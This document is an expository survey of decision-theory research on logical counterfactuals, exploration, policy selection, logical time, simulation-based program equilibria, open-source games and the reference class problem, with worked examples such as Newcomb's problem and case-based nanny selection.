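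Stiennon later found an agent that does this in a revised environment, where the observation encodes only whether the agent explores and a hidden state of the world. The agent isn't told how to separate the two, so it picks the separation that should give the highest payoff according to its prior. He proved that it gets the highest possible payoff. If the chance of exploring is 0.01%, its forecast for the action it takes is off by less than 4% of the maximum payoff in at least 99% of the cases where it doesn't explore. But it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and Stiennon expected a version of it to refuse to cross the troll's bridge.

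One commenter on the July post considered exploration a hack. The commenter argued that trying a slot machine's arms makes sense when there are more rounds to play, but that in a single decision, an agent's uncertainty about where its deliberation will lead should be enough without exploration. Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack but was willing to rely on it for the time being, because he thought the source of the uncertainty was a separate question from how to form counterfactuals.

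### Planning how to react to one's own thoughts

The version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at the start assumes that an early stage of reasoning can judge policies sensibly. This is a strong assumption because there can be so many policies. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, the agent may have to act after any of 1,023 different histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. *UDT1.01* adds that if the environment can respond to the whole policy, describing the environment takes a similarly enormous amount of data. In UDT, all this data is part of the prior, with no explanation of where it came from.

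Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An observation here is any information that affects what the agent does. It is plannable if the agent can decide beforehand how to react to it, as with a coin toss. To select a policy, however, the agent has to compute things like each policy's expected payoff. These results are also observations, because different results would lead to a different choice, and the agent has no plan for reacting to them. It could add them to its table of plans, but working out how good the larger table is would produce more unplanned observations. If a briefly run inductor selects the policy, the inductor's own prices are unplanned.

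Diffractor therefore aims for something weaker than complete updatelessness. The agent's reaction to unplanned information should never leave it worse off than if it had committed itself beforehand and ignored that information. The proposed algorithm, also called UDT1.01, improves a policy in small steps and settles for a local optimum. Its formula counts the effects of an action on the future, on the past through predictors, and on other possible histories. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, an unexpected further term corrects for early commitments having effects of their own, which the agent's later self won't take into account.

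Under strong assumptions, mixing a little UDT1.01 into an agent's existing behavior helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. But a logical inductor can't simply supply the beliefs that UDT1.01 needs. As the fifth post in the *UDT1.01* series explains, an inductor has to compute all its beliefs together, and on day n it has explicit beliefs about only polynomially many sentences, while there can be exponentially many questions about how an action in one situation affects the payoff. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the series page lists only the first five.

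In later comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't use an earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how stage f(n) should choose the policy. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski and Diffractor, answered that each extra level better protects the agent from learning too much but gives more control to a stage with too little information. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent would already have to know which information it should learn from. Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about what to be updateless about. Soto agreed with this approach, since some choices of f may work well in the real world even if none works in every possible world.

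## From 2018: learning from games that are computed but never played

Policy selection uses an earlier stage of an agent's own reasoning about the problem it faces. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) looks more broadly at any computation whose result the agent can use, including games that nobody ever plays. If an agent could learn from such games what an action leads to, it might not have to try the action in the world.

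### Earlier and later in logical time

Suppose a chess player is thinking of moving her bishop. She plays the game out in her head, finds that she loses after several moves, and leaves the bishop alone. The losing game never takes place, but what happens in it is a fact, and her real move depends on that fact. Demski says that her move is later in logical time than the losing game, which makes the game logically prior to the move.

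Here the logical order matches the order in time, because she thinks first and moves afterwards. Demski's other example is Parfit's hitchhiker, the man in the desert who gets a lift only if the driver expects him to pay. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions. Ekman has met many people, and the hitchhiker's mind is a computation much like theirs, so what Ekman has learned about faces applies to the hitchhiker too. On Demski's account, the connection between expressions and behaviour depends on a fact much earlier in logical time. Ekman's prediction can therefore match the payment even though the payment comes hours later.

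Predicting someone means trying to be later in logical time than their choice. Two agents that predict each other compete to be later, but being later can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, a driver would rather be the first to decide to go straight, so that the other driver predicts this and swerves.

Demski offered logical time as an aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. It is another way of talking about logical counterfactuals and doesn't define them. Even a simple model, which orders facts by when a theorem prover reaches them, has a problem. A predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof about an agent that searches through much longer proofs, so the agent is later by proof length but the predictor is later by axiom strength.

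### One game treated as many

An agent in a single prisoner's dilemma can examine smaller versions of the game, or the same game between players who have had less time to think. Its choice comes after those games in logical time, much as round 100 of a repeated game comes after the first 99. Demski concludes that strategies for repeated games also make sense in a single game. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a single game, a tit-for-tat agent would cooperate if a version of its opponent that had less time to think did.

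By 2019, Oesterheld had a program that does something similar, the ε-grounded FairBot, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With a small probability ε, it cooperates, and otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, until a simulated program cooperates without simulating anything. The program that ran it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the real players.

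Unfortunately, the folk theorem also applies to repeated games. If the players of an endlessly repeated game care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibria range from always cooperating to defecting nearly all the time. Demski saw no easy way to rule out the bad ones. A good player has to learn how the other one plays and also teach the other one to play better, and it is hard to define what it means to do both together. Repeating the whole repeated game to find the best strategy doesn't help, because that only makes a longer repeated game.

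*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the connection with repeated games exact for one arrangement. Before two agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated agents first see a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a 1% chance that the device runs no simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

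The deepest simulation starts last and finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of a repeated game. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. Cooperating is worth 2. Defecting is worth 3 if the agent is real, but if it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and the real ones get 1 each. The expected value of defecting is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent would do the same, because its action may causally affect what the real opponent does.

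This fails with a single simulation that contains no others, because anyone who sees a simulation knows that they are real, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for their device, with the usual drawback that it allows bad equilibria too. For example, one agent could demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10.

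A commenter on Demski's post asked when agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. The question matters once there are more than two players. If each of three FairBots simulates both of the others with probability 0.99, every program starts 1.98 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses that count as its round. It then runs every program on the same sequence with some of the opening numbers removed, which puts them in earlier rounds. With the shared sequence as a common clock, the programs satisfy a folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the equilibria available to programs that compare source code.

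### Practising on smaller decisions

In 2019 Demski turned the idea into a proposal about how agents should learn, during an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches the same problems through the mathematics of machine learning. An agent can learn a great deal about the world by watching before it ever acts. Demski thought that a capable agent should also learn a great deal by reasoning before it has seen a situation. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by playing against themselves, and from then on what limits them should be thinking time. As a procedure, the proposal looks like this:

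1. The agent learns from physical experience how its situation works.
2. It generates decisions that resemble the one it faces but are small enough to work through.
3. It computes how they turn out, or predicts this when the computation would take too long.
4. It makes the real decision in whatever way did best in these trials.

The agent must do step 2 itself. Demski credits this requirement to Jack Gallagher, who raised it in a discussion of average decision theory. Gallagher's criterion is that we should think of a decision problem as a sequence, but the agent shouldn't need to know what the sequence is. Average decision theory fails this criterion because it relies on a sequence that someone else has chosen, and that choice is already an interpretation of the problem. An agent's physical history comes in a definite order, but the agent isn't given a sequence of logical cases with its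 own position marked.

Step 3 is safe because the agent only computes its trials. A bad trial there uses computing time but doesn't change the world, so the agent survives repeated trials that could kill it if it carried them out. But step 4 is a real action, and if the trials were misleading, it can be as deadly as exploring in the world.

Imagined trials mislead an agent that has the rules wrong. If it doesn't know that a slot-machine arm is a trap, the arm will pay out every time in its imagination. Yang and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, tested whether people could improve their model of a world by simulating alternatives to what they had already seen. The alternatives people came up with were safer, but their model of the world didn't improve. Yang and Gerstenberg leave to future work whether such simulation helps people choose better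 actions, which matters more for Demski's proposal. Still, the result is a reason to expect that imagined practice won't replace the physical experience in step 1.

The agent also needs to know how the trials come out. It can run the small ones. For larger ones, Demski suggests that it test ways of reasoning on programs it can finish running, then apply the successful ones to programs it can't. A logical inductor does something like this. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a logical inductor's prices could express an agent's confidence that an opponent's program will cooperate before there is a proof either way. These predictions can be wrong, and a separate problem is that the agent may practice on the wrong cases.

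### Who tries the action first?

In chess, an imagined player can make any legal move, because the rules determine what follows regardless of who makes it or why. When a predictor is involved, the reason for an action matters. If the agent imagines a smaller copy of itself and writes in "take both boxes", the imagined predictor predicted a different program from the one that produced the action. The trial is fair only if the imagined agent reaches the action by its own reasoning.

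Suppose the agent looks at smaller versions of the five-and-ten problem, and in every one an agent like itself takes the $5. The agent still has no evidence about what happens when it takes the $10, just as if it had taken the $5 every day of its life. To get that evidence, it needs some logically earlier agent to take the $10.

That agent could explore, which at least moves the risk from the world into a computation. But, as *Predictable Exploration* points out, exploration is useful here only if the predictor can foresee it and the learner can't. Early exploration meets both conditions because an earlier stage decides whether to explore, and trials on smaller problems could meet them too.

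Sometimes an agent has no way to get a first success to learn from. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers a stricter version of the bridge troll, who also blows up the bridge if the agent has no record of successful crossings to justify crossing. This troll punishes both a pessimistic agent, which still crosses only to explore, and an optimistic one, which has no such record. Imagined crossings can't supply a first success either if the imagined troll follows the same rule. Demski doesn't count this against the agent, since nothing it could do would get it across.

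### When somebody is watching the trials

So far a bad trial wastes only time, because nobody but the agent uses the result. It can do more harm when an opponent treats hypothetical behaviour as evidence. In the device that Kovarik and colleagues describe, the real agents see every simulated defection and respond to it, which leaves them worse off.

A game may have this effect even if it is never played. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play for them, and a coin flip determines which game the programs play. On heads, they play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $100 and gives the other $200, and neither program can read the other. On tails, the programs can read each other and have to agree on how to split $1,000. Alice's program always cooperates on heads. On tails, it accepts an even split if Bob's program would have cooperated on heads, and otherwise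 demands $700.

| Bob's program on heads | Bob's gain on heads | Bob's gain on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $100 | $500 | $300 |
| Defects | $200 | $300 | $250 |

When the coin lands tails, a defection that never happened costs Bob's program $200. Bob therefore has an incentive to write a program that cooperates.

This puts the two halves of Demski's idea in some tension. Tit-for-tat in a single game works only if agents respond to what less considered versions of each other do, but if they do, practice has consequences. An opponent could punish only the actions an agent would settle on, and not those it tries out. But the opponent would have to understand the agent's reasoning quite well to tell them apart, and a cruder predictor might treat the experiment as a sign of what the agent is like.

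### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy thought Demski should have started by stating what a good agent should achieve and then worked out what that requires, because we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside. Her usual standard is a bound on regret. She wanted to know exactly what advantage, if any, an agent gains by making up practice problems. She knew of models in which prediction helps an agent earn more, but of none in which logic does. She also asked how an agent could learn the rules of chess without a training sequence.

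Demski agreed that the agent needs a history to learn the rules, but claimed that a history long enough for that may be far too short for learning to play well. Demski argued that regret may not explain why agents should learn by prediction either, since an agent could judge strategies by reward alone and leave any predicting to the strategies. If the usual guarantees miss something that seems so central to intelligence, perhaps they need improving.

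Kosoy answered that the algorithms she uses to prove bounds on regret make predictions, even though the bounds are stated only in terms of reward. This gave her a reason to include prediction in her theory, whereas she had no similar reason to include logic.

The two continued their discussion in the comments on Finnveden's post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), where Kosoy argued that decision theorists go wrong by assuming that the agent already has a model of the world and asking only how it should choose. In her view, a model makes sense only together with a way of learning it. She said that any reinforcement learner in a repeated Newcomb's problem will come to take one box, because that is when the money appears. This holds if the predictor foresees each act, but the learners studied by Bell and colleagues, whose predictor saw only their policy, came to take both boxes.

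Kosoy's own agents use incomplete hypotheses, which describe only some regularities in the environment. The agent values each hypothesis by the reward it guarantees, whatever the rest of the environment does. In XOR blackmail, one hypothesis is that termites come 1% of the time whether or not the owner pays. Under this hypothesis, an owner who refuses is guaranteed to lose at most $100 on average. A rival hypothesis, that paying prevents termites, also fits everything the owner sees. But it doesn't guarantee that a letter will arrive, so an owner who relies on it might have to spend $10,000 on removing termites every time, and the agent therefore learns to refuse.

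Counterfactual mugging is harder for such an agent, because it is unclear what experience could teach the agent that the predictor responds to what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make visible commitments so that it could observe the predictor's response. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and Kosoy answered that the commitments should expire. She also wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent must solve this problem.

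### Turing reinforcement learning

As an alternative to logic, Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning, an idea she called half-baked. The agent can use a computer to run any program for a limited time, and it knows from the start that the same program always gives the same answer. It can then form hypotheses such as "this part of the world behaves like the output of program P", and decide which programs are worth running.

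Suppose an opponent plays chess endgames perfectly. Program P₁ is short and finds the opponent's move by searching every continuation, which takes a long time. Program P₂ looks the move up in an enormous table. The two programs always give the same answer.

| | "The opponent plays like P₁" | "The opponent plays like P₂" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hypothesis | short | very long |
| Physical games needed to learn it | few | a great many |
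| Use during a game | too slow | fast |

In its free time, the agent can run both programs on many positions and learn that they agree. By combining this mathematical fact with the P₁ hypothesis, which it learned from a few real games, it can play as well as if it had learned the P₂ hypothesis directly. Kosoy thought this could become a theorem that an agent should be able to learn any combination of a mathematical and a physical hypothesis, given enough computed examples of the first and enough observations of the second. Demski agreed that this captured part of the idea. Kosoy's proposal covers steps 1 and 3 of the procedure well, but gives less detail on how the agent should find decisions like its own.

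They then tested their views on Agent Simulates Predictor. Kosoy said that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will find that the box gets filled if it takes only that box for long enough. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code, the agent will end up taking both boxes. She doubted that the second case was a fair test. She had once half-jokingly proposed a "predictor" whose entire program is an instruction to defect, with a note that it defects only because it knows you will.

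Demski asked about an agent facing its last problem of this kind. No later round can reward it for taking one box, but a predictor that has studied its code can still foresee its choice, so a predictable one-boxer would get more in this round. Kosoy replied that the agent would have to learn somehow that the predictor is reliable the first time. She added that an agent with much more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that such an agent could do this but has no reason to.

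Demski's agent would spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems chosen at random, trying in each only to get the best score in that problem. It could discover that agents do better when they settle on one box early, while the predictor can still follow their reasoning. But it might discover this too late, and then taking both boxes would be the best it could do.

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described how her own agent could learn it. The agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that simulates it and copies the predicted move. If the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor, the simulation fails and the predictor defects. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too, which guarantees it 2 per round. If it runs one, it can get at most 1.

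So computing can do harm even when the agent doesn't share the result. Kosoy's agent has to allow for the possibility that running a program affects the world, which gives it more to learn. The same applies to Demski's procedure, since the hours an agent spends on practice games may make it unpredictable.

Kosoy has since developed the approach into a theory of what she calls metacognitive agents, which form hypotheses about programs as well as about the physical world. In the simplest version, which she presents as a sketch, the agent does all its learning about programs before it acts. It has a prior over environments, some of which contain traps, and can compute what that prior predicts after any history. At this stage it needn't weigh exploration against reward, because it is only querying its own prior. This is close to Demski's safe practice, and it depends in the same way on what the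 agent already believes about the world.

### Loops in open-source games

Later work on open-source games, in which programs read each other's code before they act, describes the order of decisions more carefully. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* orders decisions by who can use information about whom. For two decisions A and B, there are four possibilities: neither can depend on the other, only B can depend on A, only A can depend on B, or each can depend on the other. The last is a loop, which is impossible when decisions are ordered by clock time, but programs can create one by reasoning about each other.

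Some loops are stable. A proof-based FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. By the same argument, a program that defects if it can prove its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, defects against itself. This is a small-scale version of the folk theorem's problem, since more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling. The post concludes that the programmer has to specify which one the program should look for. Other loops are unstable, such as when a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate plays against itself. It can't find such a proof, because the proof would make it defect, so it cooperates.

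Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs like these more rigorously. Their programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as a real program must, and the proof checker Lean verifies the theorems about them. The paper also settles a matchup that earlier work had left open, between a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

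They then let programs see less. Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. At one extreme this identifies the opponent exactly, and at the other it reveals nothing and the players are back in the ordinary game. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain. It also increased how much cooperation emerged when more successful programs became more common. Tit-for-tat across logical time would presumably need a fair amount of transparency too. In this model, though, a designer decides what each program can learn about the other, while Demski's agent has to find its evidence for itself. (Language models have begun to write programs for such games, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that their programs analyse the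 opponent's code and adapt to it.)

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, an approach that needs neither a designer nor access to code. For these agents, a decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too, so an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy can cooperate for the reason EDT gives. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior gives some weight to the true description of the world, agents included, their play approaches an equilibrium in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens but may remain wrong about actions that nobody takes.

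These agents also don't need to be told which other agents resemble them, because their prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of dissimilar ones. Meulemans and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of two agents by how well their programs compress together.

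## After 2019: which past cases count as the same decision

We can measure how similar two programs are by how well they compress together, but an agent that learns from other agents' decisions must also decide which similarities matter and how similar is enough. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. It arises because a single case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ. Choosing which awakenings to count in the Sleeping Beauty problem and choosing a sequence in average decision theory are both versions of it.

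Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the general problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 are former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who is both. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. An old rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. But the narrowest class here contains only Alfred, and neither of the other two small classes lies inside the other. (These particular counts happen to settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is in both groups, so Alfred must have paid. If 12 people had paid, the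 frequencies would be almost the same and the question would be open.)

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the rival accounts of probability, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers see it as a problem only for people who define probabilities as frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a point similar to Hájek's about medicine. A doctor who treats a patient's probability of recovery as a degree of belief still has to choose which objective considerations to base it on.

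Choosing a reference class is harder when the agent has to make a decision, because it needs a frequency for every available action, and there may be some actions that nobody in the best-fitting class took.

### Weighting cases by similarity

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, avoid drawing a boundary around a class and give each past case a weight instead. A case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. Facing a new problem p, the agent scores each act by adding up, over all the remembered cases in which somebody chose that act,

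s(p, q) × u(r),

where s is the similarity of the two problems, from 0 to 1, and u is the utility of the result. It then chooses the act with the highest score. The agent needs no list of possible states of the world and no probabilities.

Their book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, has the example of parents who choose a nanny by her references. Suppose the child is a newborn and there are two candidates:

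| Candidate | Child in the earlier job | Utility | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two years old | 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| A | newborn | −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| B | newborn | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.7, so the parents hire A. If they thought looking after a two-year-old was slightly less like looking after a newborn, and lowered the 0.7 to 0.6, A would score 2.4 and they would hire B, even though the references were the same.

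The parents could also use an average, dividing each candidate's score by the sum of her similarity weights. B then wins 3 to about 2.1, even with the original weights. A would win only if the parents gave her job with the two-year-old a similarity above 0.9, rating it closer to their own situation than the jobs with newborns. So the agent needs a similarity function and a rule for combining cases, and can't get either from the cases alone.

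An act that nobody has tried scores zero, so the agent's choice depends on which results have positive utility. Suppose an agent has always chosen the $5 bill over the $10 bill. If it values each bill at its face value, the $5 has a positive score and the $10 scores zero, so it takes the $5 forever. If its threshold for positive utility were $7, the $5 would count as −2 and the agent would try the $10. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* calls this threshold an aspiration level. The agent's mistake is a little different from a spurious counterfactual, because it has no belief about the $10 rather than a false one, but it still ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

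An agent can get evidence about untried acts by letting a case count towards acts that resemble the one taken. The book's example is a seller who asked $10 and found no buyer. She can safely conclude that asking $12 would have failed too. If she had sold at $10, she would have learned much less about $12. These inferences seem right only because we already know how buyers respond to prices. A similarity function that weights the two cases so differently already contains the counterfactual the agent wanted to learn.

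### Counterfactuals from peers

A proposal on LessWrong goes further and uses other agents' cases to define counterfactuals. It represents an agent as one action and the consequence that followed. Agents in a set are peers if any two who take the same action get the same consequence. A counterfactual for an agent is then the list of actions and consequences found in some set of its peers. It means something like "if I, or an agent essentially identical to me, do this, that will happen". The supposition is no longer impossible, because some agent in the set really took the action. The proposal is modelled on the work of Bruno de Finetti, who derived talk of a coin's unknown chance of landing heads from beliefs about a whole sequence of tosses whose order doesn't matter.

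This is useful only if the agent can recognise its peers before it knows its own result. The proposal includes a sketch of how to do this. The agent starts with a few cases it already trusts, such as its own past decisions, and looks for a larger group whose results match them wherever the actions overlap. Suppose an agent that has always taken the $5 bill finds a group in which the $5 bill was worth $5 and the $10 bill was worth $10. It can adopt the group as peers and expect $10 from the action it has never tried. To conclude that the $10 bill is worthless, it would need a matching group in which somebody took the $10 bill and got nothing. Material implication requires no such evidence and allows any payoff for an untaken action. However, an agent that searched through every possible group would find many that match by accident.

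Now suppose we have watched a great many people play Newcomb's problem with $100 in the transparent box. Everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, and everyone who took both got $100. The proposal considers five views about who our peers are:

- nobody we watched
- the one-boxers if we take one box, and some of the two-boxers if we take both
- both groups
- only the two-boxers
- only the one-boxers

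If nobody is a peer, the record gives no guidance. The author finds this too sceptical, because for most things we do, somebody has already done the same and had the same experience. Saying that our peers depend on what we do amounts to counting both groups, since either way we get what the people who acted like us got, which makes one box worth $1,000,000 and two worth $100. Someone could also count only the two-boxers and then take one box, but the author says it would be surprising if the people who get the same results as us tended to do the opposite.

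That doesn't answer someone who counts only the two-boxers and then takes both boxes. They expect $100 and get $100, so they never see evidence that they were wrong to leave out the one-boxers. An agent can keep taking the $5 bill in the same way.

### Too many peers, or none

In the comments, one reader imagined a player in a yellow shirt and another in a red one. Saying that the shirts make no difference is circular if it means that the first player would have got the same result in a red shirt, because that uses a counterfactual to define counterfactuals. The author replied that results determine who is a peer, and that whether we pay attention to shirts depends on our inductive assumptions. The reader then asked whether someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem is a peer of someone who opens a box at random and finds $1,000,000.

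The definition is even looser for people who act differently, because it places no condition on them. A man who took the $5 counts as a peer of a stranger who took a $10 bill that turned out to be forged, which implies that the man would have got nothing by taking the $10. If we tighten the definition until only exact duplicates qualify, a deterministic agent's peers all do what it does, and the class again provides no information about the other action. The author considers the central difficulty to be that some agents who act differently have to count as peers, but not all of them can. The author also grants that for some problems the class may contain only the agent itself.

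Another difficulty is that we usually know more about our own reasons than about anyone else's. A two-boxer we watched may have taken both boxes because the predictor had secretly contracted to pay him $2,000,000 to do so, while we are considering it because we find the argument for CDT convincing. The author raised this point but still thought it unreasonable to suppose that we differ enough from everyone else to justify taking both boxes against a predictor with a perfect record. The gap is wider for a program that can read its own source code, since it knows exactly how it reaches its decision and may know nothing about how the others reached theirs.

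### Equal frequencies and different advice

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, two-boxers sometimes find the million. With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, the record of 1,000 players might look like this:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 495 players got $1,000,000 | 5 players got $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 5 players got $0 | 495 players got $1,000 |
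| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers with a full box and the two-boxers with an empty one form a set of peers, and this set favours one-boxing. Everyone who had a full box also forms a set of peers, as does everyone who had an empty one, but in both sets two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The proposal would exclude such sets by counting only results that occurred in some minimum share of cases. If the minimum is half of those who took the same action, only the results of the 495 remain in each column, and the agent takes one box.

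There is a respectable argument for the opposite choice. The philosopher Wesley Salmon required a reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the frequency. The contents of the opaque box obviously change the frequencies, so by this standard we should divide the players by what was in it. Two-boxing then does better in each half. The disagreement between EDT and CDT about Newcomb's problem is here a disagreement about the reference class. (As Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody can check with finite data that a class is homogeneous in Salmon's sense.)

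In medicine, dividing the class is often clearly right. In the LessWrong proposal's example, a doctor looks at other doctors' records and finds that 75% of treated patients recovered, compared with 25% of untreated ones. Suppose that mild cases always recover and severe ones never do, with or without the drug. If doctors gave the drug to 75 of 100 mild cases and 25 of 100 severe ones, the records would show exactly these figures, although the drug does nothing. The author would handle such records with the standard statistical methods for observational data, which would compare mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe.

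In both records, something the decision maker may not be able to see is correlated with the action and accounts for most of the difference in results. A defender of FDT would say that we should split the patients into separate groups but keep the players in one, because the prediction depends on the player's decision function, while the severity of an illness doesn't depend on the doctor's. That may well be right, but it depends on why the hidden fact and the action are correlated, which frequencies alone can't establish.

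Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Decision Theory*, try to model decisions without describing the hidden facts. Their agent has only a record of acts and the consequences that followed. In the main example, an employee can clock out with any of five coloured cards, and a machine then adds money to the employee's canteen card. After five tries with each, red has the highest average, €3.40, followed by green at €3.00, so a rule based on averages selects red. If each card's results are independent draws from one fixed distribution, suitable rules of this kind settle on the right choice as the record grows. Jansen and colleagues also allow for small departures from this assumption.

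They describe a case in which the assumption fails badly. The machine has three states, which pay the following amounts in euros:

| Card | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Green | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 8 | 2 | 3 |

While the employee is experimenting, the machine goes into state 1 if the card is red and into state 3 otherwise. Red therefore always pays €4, and the other cards pay €2 or €3. Afterwards, the machine's state is random. The employee keeps using red because of the earlier results, even though it now pays the least in every state.

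But if the machine kept responding to the card as it did before, red would be the right choice, even though every other card pays more in every state. This is Newcomb's problem with a machine in place of the predictor. The employee needs to know whether the machine will respond to an ordinary choice as it did to an experiment. Garrabrant's exploring agents got this wrong because their predictor could foresee their ordinary choices but not their experiments.

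### Making many predictions at once

The title of Roth and Tolbert's paper refers to resolving the reference class problem "at scale", meaning for a model that makes predictions about many people. A hospital might have two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Both could be right on average for every class anyone has thought to check, yet disagree about many patients. The hospital's choice of which model to use in deciding who gets nurse visits would then seem arbitrary.

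The solution is to use the cases where the models disagree as a reference class. Suppose that for a tenth of the patients, one model's estimates are all well above the other's, with averages of 50% and 30%. The hospital looks up what share of these patients returned. Whatever the share is, at least one model's average must be off by 10 percentage points or more. If it is 48%, the hospital raises the lower model's estimates for this group by 18 points, which reduces that model's average squared error by 0.18² × 0.1 = 0.00324. It then looks for another group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. For models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert give a rough figure of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points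 to bring them within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

This result removes much of the arbitrariness for an insurer or a hospital but, as Roth and Tolbert say, it doesn't help with Alfred. In the version with 12 payers, a model can match the frequencies for the scouts, the Canadians and the whole crowd while giving Alfred any probability from 0 to 1. The result also doesn't help with an action that nobody takes. If everyone in the data took the $5, two models could assign completely different values to the $10 bill, and the procedure would never correct either one because there would be no cases in which to compare them.

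### Adding cases that never happened

An agent with too few cases might add hypothetical ones. In an example from *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time and learns on the way that road B was closed. She will obviously take road A again. But her memory contains no case of anyone taking road B, so the formula gives road B a score of zero, as though she knew nothing about it. The book suggests adding a hypothetical case in which she took road B and arrived late.

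Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, asked when such additions improve predictions. Their reasoner is logically omniscient. It considers every hypothesis from the start, gives each a fixed weight, and misses nothing that follows from them. It can have an opinion about what would have happened if the US government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, because some hypotheses about bail-outs fit what actually happened and also cover the imagined rescue. But adding its conclusion to the data never changes its predictions:

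1. The reasoner drops every hypothesis that actual events have refuted, and predicts using the total weight of those that remain.
2. To judge an imagined case, it consults the remaining hypotheses that cover that case.
3. It adds the imagined case to its data only if all of these hypotheses that have any weight lead to the same outcome, or to the same range of outcomes.
4. The added case can rule out only hypotheses that lead to some other outcome. By step 3, these had no weight.
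5. The total weight behind each prediction is therefore the same as before.

A standard Bayesian reasoner can't reach step 3, because each of its hypotheses is a complete history of the world, and no complete history contains both what happened and what didn't. Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that such a reasoner can't assess counterfactuals, much as an agent that is certain of its action has no probabilities conditional on its other possible actions.

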